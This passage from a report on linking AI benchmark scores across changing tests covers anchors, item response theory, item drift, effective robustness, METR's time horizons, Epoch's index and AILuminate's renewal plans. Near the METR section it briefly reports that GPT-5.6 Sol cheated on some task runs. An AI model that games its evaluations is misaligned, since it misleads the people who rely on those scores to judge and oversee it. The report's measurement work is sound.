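3. Converted back, that is about 88%.

The inverse normal scale, which Recht and colleagues used to compare the old and new ImageNet images, would give 89%. Chance affects the result more than the choice between the two scales does. The 95% interval for B's old-test score is about 86% to 91% with 1,000 items in each test, and 78% to 94% with 100.

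Contamination of a single anchor affects every score that depends on it. If A's true score on the old test was 72% and leaked items inflated it, the new test would be harder by only 0.74, and B would have scored about 83% on the old test. A and B can still be compared directly because both took the new test, but the comparison of B with model C would change. C scored 85% on the old test before its company withdrew the model, so B looks better than C if the link uses A's inflated score and worse if it uses 72%.

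The calculation assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for every model. Checking this requires a second anchor, such as model D. If D scored 60% on the old test, it should score 31% on the new one with an equal shift. If it actually scores 40%, the shift isn't equal, and a straight line through the two anchors puts B at 92%. That figure is also uncertain, because B is stronger than both anchors and the relationship may not stay linear beyond them.

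Scores do not always shift equally between versions of a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined the two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and found that an equal shift was a poor fit for the models scored on both. It estimates that detecting a 10% departure from an equal shift would take 23 to 31 shared models, and recommends choosing these anchor models in advance from different model families and across the range of scores.

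Designers of school examinations usually link tests through shared items, because pupils rarely take several versions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models can answer every item, so the models themselves can link the tests. Some leaderboards have used neither method. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has run two versions of its leaderboard that have no common scale. It suggests linking them through the tasks that both took from a collection called Big Bench.

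### Item response theory

The calculation for models A and B treats each test as a single unit. Item response theory instead estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

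If a is the same for every item, this becomes the simpler Rasch model. With a = 1, the log-odds of a right answer are θ − b, so an item that is one unit harder lowers every model's log-odds by one, which is the equal shift from the example. If the new items have a higher a than the old ones, the gaps between models are wider on the new test, and no single shift can link the two tests.

A tester starts from a table of models and items with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. One way to fit the model is:

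1. Guess each model's ability from its overall score.
2. Holding the abilities fixed, find the a and b for each item that make the observed answers most probable.
3. Holding the items fixed, do the same for each model's θ.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values stop changing.

A model that gets everything right would have an infinite ability estimate, so testers mildly penalize extreme values. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in tests of an agent that its developers keep changing, and treats each past run of the agent as a separate test-taker.

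After the fit, testers can hold the item values fixed and estimate a new model's ability from whichever items it has answered, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does. They can then compare two models that answered different items from the same calibrated collection.

If testers calibrate two collections separately, they still have to link them. The fit determines abilities and difficulties only relative to each other. Adding 1 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, and so does doubling all of them and halving every a. Each collection's scale therefore has its own zero point and its own unit. Anchor items give the conversion:

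b(old scale) = k × b(new scale) + m

If three anchor items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and −0.8, 0 and 0.8 on the new one, then k is 1.25 and m is 1. Abilities convert in the same way, so an ability of 0.4 on the new scale is 1.25 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.5 on the old one.

The conversion is an estimate, and its error affects every later comparison. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links collections that change every period. It repeats the conversion for many plausible sets of item values, so the spread of the results includes the conversion's uncertainty. It also gives more weight to anchors with more responses and drops any anchor whose estimates fail a standard convergence check in either period.

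Item response models may also help separate models that all score near the top of a test, though large gaps in estimated ability can make them look more useful for this than they are. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to several safety tests. On one of them, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The ability scale stretches differences between high scores. On a test of 500 equally difficult items, a model with five failures has log-odds of passing an item of 4.6 and a model with one failure has 6.2, though a difference of four failures could easily be due to chance. The estimated abilities separate the models reliably only if the gaps between the estimates are larger than their margins of error.

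Maintainers can use the same statistics to decide when to replace an item. MLCommons is building a system to renew AILuminate's prompts, which will retire prompts when they stop separating models rather than on fixed dates. After every change, the system will also check the balance of difficulty and the coverage of 12 types of hazard. To keep the difficulty constant, MLCommons will need anchors to place new prompts on the old scale.

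### Items that drift

An anchor item is useful only if its difficulty stays the same. An item has drifted if it has become easier or harder for models of the same ability, for example because its answer has leaked or gone out of date. Specialists in educational testing call the general problem differential item functioning, and a standard check works as follows:

1. Estimate each model's ability from all the anchor items.
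2. For each item, fit the equation: log-odds of a right answer = c₀ + c₁ × ability + c₂ × group, where the group is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones.
3. Flag the item if c₂ is clearly different from zero.
4. Estimate the abilities again without the flagged items, and repeat until the check flags nothing new.

Suppose that, between two calibrations, three anchors each appear harder by 0.2 and a fourth appears easier by 1.6. The first three suggest that the scale has moved by 0.2, and the fourth has probably leaked. If the tester keeps all four, the average change is −0.25 instead of 0.2, so the link is off by 0.45, or roughly nine percentage points for a model that scores 70%.

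The check finds only items that behave differently from the rest. If three of the four anchors had leaked, it would flag the one that hadn't, and if all four had leaked equally, it would flag nothing.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* tried to find leaked anchors by comparing models from before and after each benchmark's release. In one collection of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough for a clean comparison. In a larger collection of 69 models, the few clean ones were old and weak, so the method couldn't separate leakage from ability. The estimated effect for GSM8K was +1.72 or −0.78 depending on how the researchers averaged the items. The estimate was stable only for a benchmark released in the middle of the period, when clean and exposed models had similar abilities.

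This is why the researchers compared original questions with paraphrases instead. But paraphrasing can also change a question's difficulty. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so the researchers had to subtract a clean model's gap from every result. The ranking still barely changed between the two versions (a correlation of 0.997). In a simulation, leakage had to favour half of the models by about 16 points before the order changed noticeably.

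Even when the ranking is stable, the anchors can distort comparisons between years. If every model from 2026 has trained on the anchor items and no model from 2023 has, the ranking within each year can be correct while the link exaggerates the progress from 2023 to 2026.

The same check can compare groups other than old and new models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, then tests the remaining items against them. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for items that favour particular model families. In that paper, "anchor" means a set of items used to score models, not a link between tests. In the tinyBenchmarks method, which *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) adapts, it means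 100 items that represent a larger benchmark.

### Several abilities and too few models

The two-parameter model gives each language model a single ability, θ. As *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, a language model with a higher θ therefore has a higher predicted chance of answering each item correctly, which can't be right if one is better at law and another at programming.

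A link becomes less accurate when the mix of subjects changes between tests. Suppose the old test is half programming and half general knowledge, and the new one is mostly programming. If B is especially good at programming and A isn't, the change lowers A's score more than it would lower B's. The shift of 1.19 measured on A is then too large for B, and the estimate of 88% is too high.

This problem is more serious for some tests than for others. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that abilities estimated from different benchmarks agreed closely for most of the tests it used on pretrained models. They agreed less closely for a second group of tests, which included competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Researchers can estimate several abilities for each model, or add a term for how well each model suits each item, as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* does,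 but either change requires estimating more values from the same models.

Benchmarks often have thousands of questions but only a few dozen models, whereas school examinations have thousands of pupils and perhaps 50 questions. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions made the estimates of models' abilities more accurate but did little to improve the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination, which required more models. Models also tend to make similar mistakes, so ten versions from one company provide less information than ten unrelated models.

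New models can also be stronger than all the anchors. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) deals with this by generating new items near the limit of such a model's ability and attaching them to a Rasch scale that a panel of older models defined. But the older models may fail nearly all the new items. Their answers then show that the items are hard but not how hard, and the new model's answers alone can't separate its ability from the items' difficulty. Adding somewhat stronger models to the panel every few months would avoid such a large gap in ability between the panel and the new model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies on such overlaps to connect many benchmarks over long periods.

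### Effective robustness

When testers link two tests, a model that departs from the common pattern is a source of error. In robustness research, the departure can be the result of interest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on a test with distribution shift. β(acc₁) is the expected accuracy on the shifted test for an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of both accuracies for 78 ImageNet models that had no special training for robustness.

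In the table, the shift lowers an ordinary model's log-odds by 0.6. The accuracies of the last two models come from Taori and colleagues' illustration, and the other numbers are invented.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 45% | 15 | 45% | 0 |
| Q | 95% | 91% | 4 | 91% | 0 |
| R | 80% | 75% | 5 | 69% | +6 |
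| S | 90% | 76% | 14 | 83% | −7 |

P and Q both do exactly as well as their standard accuracy predicts, so Q's much smaller drop does not show that it is more robust than P. R is more robust than S, even though S has the higher accuracy on both tests.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. The line fitted almost perfectly for the replicated ImageNet images and nearly as well for ObjectNet, a set of photos of objects in varied scenes. Methods that helped with artificial distortions usually gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Some models trained on far more data did best, but they were only one or two points above the line for the replicated images, and another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

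Effective robustness can rise even when a model becomes less accurate on the shifted test. Models trained to resist small adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But among versions of ResNet50, accuracy on those frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without this training. The training had lowered standard accuracy so much that the shifted accuracy predicted from it fell even further. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a training method causes, and recommend a method only if both measures are positive.

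A straight line also doesn't fit every test. ImageNet-A contains only photos that a ResNet50 got wrong. Weaker models score near chance on it, while scores rise steeply among stronger models, so the trend bends at ResNet50's accuracy.

To compare effective robustness over time, testers have to keep the same baseline models. If they fit a new line every year to that year's ordinary models, an old model's effective robustness can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

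*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of standard test matters even more. The paper compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, using the replicated ImageNet images as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted test and makes its actual accuracy there look better by comparison.

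Their remedy is to predict the shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once:

log-odds of the predicted accuracy = w₁ × log-odds(acc on test 1) + w₂ × log-odds(acc on test 2) + c

In an experiment with 148 models, ImageNet-trained models had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on a replication of CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the only standard test. Using both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as standard tests reduced this to 0.6 points and lowered the average error of the predicted accuracies from 2.2 points to just under 1. It also reduced the apparent advantage of models like CLIP over ImageNet-trained ones.

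Adding a second predictor never worsens the fit to the models used to estimate it, so a better fit alone doesn't prove that the first measure was wrong. The reversal between the two standard tests is stronger evidence. The remedy assumes that the standard tests are much more similar to each other than to the shifted one. If a web-based standard test contained many drawings, controlling for it would remove part of a model's real advantage on drawings. For commercial models with secret training data, nobody outside the company knows which standard tests to use.

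### Whether robustness comes with performance

If accuracy under a shift follows accuracy on the standard test so closely, measuring robustness separately might seem unnecessary. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that, for rewording and other mild changes, robustness on a task emerges naturally once models have mastered it, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring it.

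Nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 versions that differed in wording, number of worked examples, meaningless added characters and temperature. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across the combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

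Most of that variation is between datasets, though. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, so the result mainly shows that models answer easy questions more consistently than hard ones. Models with similar accuracy on the same dataset could differ widely in robustness. On IMDB, the nine models scored between 95% and 97% for accuracy, but their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a reading test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%. With 100 questions each, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

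Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare the results with a random baseline. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would be right all 24 times on only 48% of questions. The models did much better than this baseline, but they would do so whenever some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance on nine-tenths of the questions and a 70% chance on the rest. Its accuracy is still 97%, but it would be right all 24 times on about 88% of the questions. The comparison therefore isn't evidence of special robustness.

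Their second source of evidence is ToRR, a published benchmark on reading tables, where performance and robustness had a correlation of 0.91 at the dataset level. On its financial questions, however, the correlation across all 14 models is about −0.1, rising to about 0.6 when the weakest model is excluded. That model, a small Llama, had 4% accuracy but the highest robustness, at 63%, because a model that nearly always fails is very consistent.

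The claim is plausible for tasks. When models improve from 60% to 97% on a benchmark, their answers will probably also become more consistent. But the claim is little help in choosing between two models that both score 97%, or in checking whether an update has made a model less consistent. Phi-4, for instance, had a high reported score on GSM8K but failed at least one phrasing of most questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that their conclusions may not extend to closed models or strong attacks, and AISI found only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack.

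### Practice on the test task

Newer models may score higher on a test partly because they were trained more on that type of task, even if their training data did not include the test's questions. For example, a developer might include multiple-choice questions in the pretraining data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between older and newer models misleading.

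They tested 56 base models and fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + δN

where r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so δ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

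The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing it on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave this practice to only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage similar to the newer models', and it disappeared once all the models had the practice. Newer models had shown no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag in the usual format, but they did better after the researchers rewrote the questions as MMLU-style multiple choice. Memorized questions would be unlikely to help only in the new format, so practice with the format is the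 better explanation.

The result compares models at equal computing power. Developers have also increased the computing power they use, so the result doesn't mean that models had stopped improving. The models compared date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters.

Giving models equal practice before a test also makes different tests rank them more similarly. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. This raised the average rank agreement between two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of model pairs they put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Some differences that seem to reflect separate abilities may therefore come from unequal practice.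 If so, an item response model with one ability would fit better after the correction. The agreement may be lower on tests in general, because the study excluded six benchmarks with anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

The correction depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% with the source. They propose a method that needs no separate training set:

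1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Have it answer the test questions many times, without showing it the correct answers.
3. Reward it for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on.

Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points before the procedure and by almost nothing after it. One version, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. When Wang and Heckel used half the questions for practice and the other half for testing, the results were nearly the same, so the models hadn't merely adapted to particular questions.

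The 27 points are still a real difference for anyone who uses the models as released. Giving models equal practice measures what they could do after preparation, which helps in judging progress in the underlying models. A test of whether an update has made a deployed system less robust should use the system as it is, without extra practice. The correction also requires permission to train the model, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems. They can instead run an older and a newer model on several question formats and see whether the newer one's lead depends on the format.

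## What long-running series show when their tests change

Organisations that publish the same measure year after year have had to change their tests while people were relying on the results. Most of these series measure capability, not robustness, but their maintainers also have to distinguish changes in the models from changes in the test.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon, as METR (2026) defines it, is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, which METR either times or estimates. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the success rates:

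P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, a model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 30% of four-hour tasks and 80% of six-minute tasks. This is close to item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty.

In January, METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, so 102 carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. It also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a program from AISI. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

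METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the horizons of three of these models in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

o3's horizon fell 17% with the new software and rose 55% with the new tasks, for an overall rise of 29% (0.83 × 1.55 = 1.29). Chance probably accounts for some of both changes. On the new tasks, the choice of software made almost no difference to o3's horizon.

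The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Progress therefore looks faster, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new doubling time is inside the old confidence interval, but that isn't very reassuring, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and most of the tasks are the same in both suites.

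METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. By the standard in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, that is too few to check whether the estimates all shifted equally. Companies had withdrawn some of the other models, and some were too old to work with the new software without major changes. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either suite, but METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both times, so the two trends share their earliest points.

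In March, METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. A penalty had made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, exaggerating the growth between them. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR could also correct the horizons of withdrawn models, because this required only their stored results.

In the same analysis, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, with no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it. A model that became more reliable on easy tasks could therefore score worse on the 50% horizon, METR's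 headline measure. The 80% horizon nearly doubled in the recalculation, to more than two hours, so it is the better measure of reliability. Neither horizon shows whether a model still succeeds when someone rewords or disturbs the task, which would take a second set of runs on altered versions of the same tasks.

For the strongest models, the horizon also depends heavily on a few tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the 34 public tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, so contamination may not explain the drop. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems, which the model generally does well on. Errors in the estimated task lengths may have inflated the 12-hour figure by a similar amount, though METR is very unsure of this.

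A progress report from METR (2026) already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated. In June 2026, METR gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The two higher figures are far beyond the longest task in the suite, so they depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The rule for scoring cheating therefore affects the result more than anything METR changed in January or March, and a series that switched rules between two models would be impossible to interpret.

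### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR updates one kind of test, while the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. Its index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The method estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope corresponds to an item's discrimination.

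The paper fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough if the models' benchmarks overlap. An old model and a new one that share no benchmark can still be compared if a third model was tested on some of the benchmarks used for each.

The scale needs two fixed points, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. The other scores can change whenever new results come in, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed.

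Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2.0 on its internal scale, GPT-5 at 4.0 and a newer model at 5.2. The newer model's index score is 130 + 20 × (3.2 / 2.0) = 162. If a new benchmark then lowers the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.8, GPT-5 still scores 150 by definition, but the newer model rises to 130 + 20 × (3.2 / 1.8) = 165.6, even though nobody has retested it.

Published scores do move by amounts like this. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported 166 on 23 October. The cause could be new results, a shift in a fixed point or a change of method, because Epoch AI also moved to a Bayesian model in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The two-point difference is smaller than the usual uncertainty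 for a leading model. For example, Epoch AI's September table gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 161, with a 90% interval from 159 to 164.

Models should be compared using scores from the same edition, but people read jumps between editions as progress. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Subtracting its predecessor's October score of 166, which came from a different edition, gives eight points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

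Scores near 100% are another weak point. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to how much depends on that choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with a typical error of ten points at mid-range, using 99.99% instead would raise the capability that best fits one perfect score by about two points. A model's other results reduce the effect, but the strongest models have the most perfect scores, so the choice could matter most for them.

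Faults in its data also affect the index. External results for different models often come from different testing software, and developers supplied the scores for older tests such as GSM8K and HellaSwag. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well enough on them to establish their difficulty. The index can't independently confirm METR's trend, because METR's time horizons are one of the index's inputs, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

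It is also unclear what one point means. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In item response theory, such a gain adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that capability itself grew steadily.

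Very little of this index concerns robustness. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 inputs, one of which is Adversarial NLI, a reading test whose items people wrote to fool earlier models. Two models with the same index score could differ widely in how they handle rewording or attack. The method would work for robustness, though. Epoch AI already fits separate scores for particular fields. Astra, for example, has a general score of 166 but scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A robustness index could link attack tests through the models they share, provided the tests used comparable budgets and judges. Otherwise the fit would treat a weaker attacker as an easier benchmark for every model, when it may be easier only for some.

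### The same model under two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, passes on its actions and controls what the model can remember. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to its earlier puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same puzzles and the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing long contexts.

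Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the other harness gives a score closer to what a customer using OpenAI's features would get. But if a maintainer had switched from one to the other between two models, 37 points of apparent progress would have come from the change of harness. The gap also shows that Astra isn't robust to such a change. Finding out how unusual this is would require running other models on both harnesses.

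Differences like this often go unexplained because nobody recorded the settings. Epoch AI attributes discrepancies between its scores and other published ones to evaluation settings, but says benchmark administrators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

Holding the harness fixed also has a drawback. In the cyberattack task series described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what current models can do. Recent models gain the most from higher limits, so the fixed limit probably also hides some of the progress.

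If AISI lifted the budget cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. The cap is now partly a way to keep a saturated test in use. The test still measures how much a model can do on a small budget, but that gets further from ordinary use each year. Running a few models both with and without the cap would at least show how fast the results are diverging.

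### AILuminate's plan for renewal

METR and Epoch AI mostly changed their tests when the old ones were no longer hard enough. MLCommons wants to make replacement routine for AILuminate, its test of how models respond to hazardous requests. Of these series, AILuminate comes closest to measuring robustness in the ordinary sense, since many of the models it tests were trained to refuse such requests. Much of the replacement system is still a plan, and MLCommons says it is building the first working parts during 2026.

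| | In place in version 1.0 | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 24,000 private prompts from contracted writers | Prompts from staff, volunteers, specialists and members of the public who have qualified |
| Replacement | Reserve sets that can rotate in | Retirement based on each prompt's measured performance |
| Balance | Coverage of 12 types of hazard | New checks of coverage, difficulty and language after every change |
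| Human review | Where someone judges it necessary | A published measure of how much of the set people have checked |

Before a rotation, the organisers could run the reserve prompts and the current prompts on the same models to measure any difference in difficulty directly, which could help with comparability.

Retiring prompts by performance is riskier for comparisons. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 5%, and that no model fails on 600 of those prompts any more. The organisers would have good reason to retire those 600, because they can't be used to compare the models' safety. If the replacements resemble the other 400 prompts, the same model will fail on about 125 of the new 1,000, or 12.5%, and would appear much less safe even though it hasn't changed. The planned check on difficulty could prevent this, either by keeping enough easy prompts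 or by adjusting the scores, but MLCommons has yet to publish the technical details.

Another planned change could shift the scores even if the prompts stay the same. A language model currently grades the responses, but MLCommons intends to send cases where the model's grade is uncertain to human reviewers, arguing that these cases are often the most important. This should make the grades more accurate, but the organisers would need to grade some old responses both ways to compare new results with old ones.

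### Models that change behind the same name

All these series rely on the model staying the same between tests. But a company can update a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers, without changing the model's name.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on such a test and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, even if neither can tell whether a number is prime. A switch from one habit to the other would therefore look like a total collapse. A later version of the study used a mixture of primes and other numbers and reported a fall from 84% to 51%, about the level of guessing.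 The model's behaviour had changed, but most of the original 95-point drop came from the choice of numbers.

The same problem has appeared with newer models. Liu and colleagues noticed OpenAI moving the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a different version in February 2024 because they were testing every week. In 2026, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Claude Mythos Preview after publishing results for an earlier one. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that a capability jump doesn't always require a new release.

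AISI knew it had a different checkpoint, but an ordinary customer usually wouldn't know. An outsider who sees a sudden change in a hosted model's scores can rule out a few explanations by regrading stored responses and by rerunning an open model in the same harness to check that its score hasn't changed. If neither check explains the change, the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a new filter. Only the company can say which, but the distinction may not matter much to someone tracking the robustness of the whole service.

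### Practices that keep a series readable

Labeling each result with its test version is the easiest protection. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels the 1.0 and 1.1 results and publishes the raw data and analysis code, so readers can see that the 289-minute and 320-minute results for Opus 4.5 come from different suites. For an index that re-estimates everything at each update, the edition date serves as the version label. The label also has to cover the harness, the budget, the grader and the rule for cheating, because changes to each of these have shifted a result by more than a typical gap between competing models.

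*Re-running old models* is possible only while they remain available. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew the models, and had to use the old software to do it. If METR had waited for the new software, the revised series would have lost two of the models linking it to earlier results. Open models are safer for this purpose because the maintainers can keep their own copies, but they may not be strong enough to calibrate the hardest tasks.

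An overlap period works best when it covers every combination of old and new test suites and software. METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on both suites, using both the old and new software. If it had compared only the old suite on the old software with the new suite on the new software, it couldn't have told whether lower scores came from harder tasks or worse software. Three models are too few to measure the effect precisely, but enough to detect a large one.

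*Publishing revisions* means giving the old value, the new value and the reason, and keeping the result of every attempt. METR could not have made the March correction for withdrawn models if it had saved only their final horizons.

When the test setup changes, a robustness series needs results for the same model under the old and new setups, on both ordinary and altered inputs. Suppose a model scores 90% on ordinary questions and 80% on reworded ones, and a new harness fixes some formatting errors, raising the scores to 92% and 86%. The drop shrinks from ten points to six although the model hasn't changed. A maintainer who re-ran only the ordinary questions would see a seemingly harmless two-point shift and wrongly attribute the other four points gained on reworded questions to the next model.
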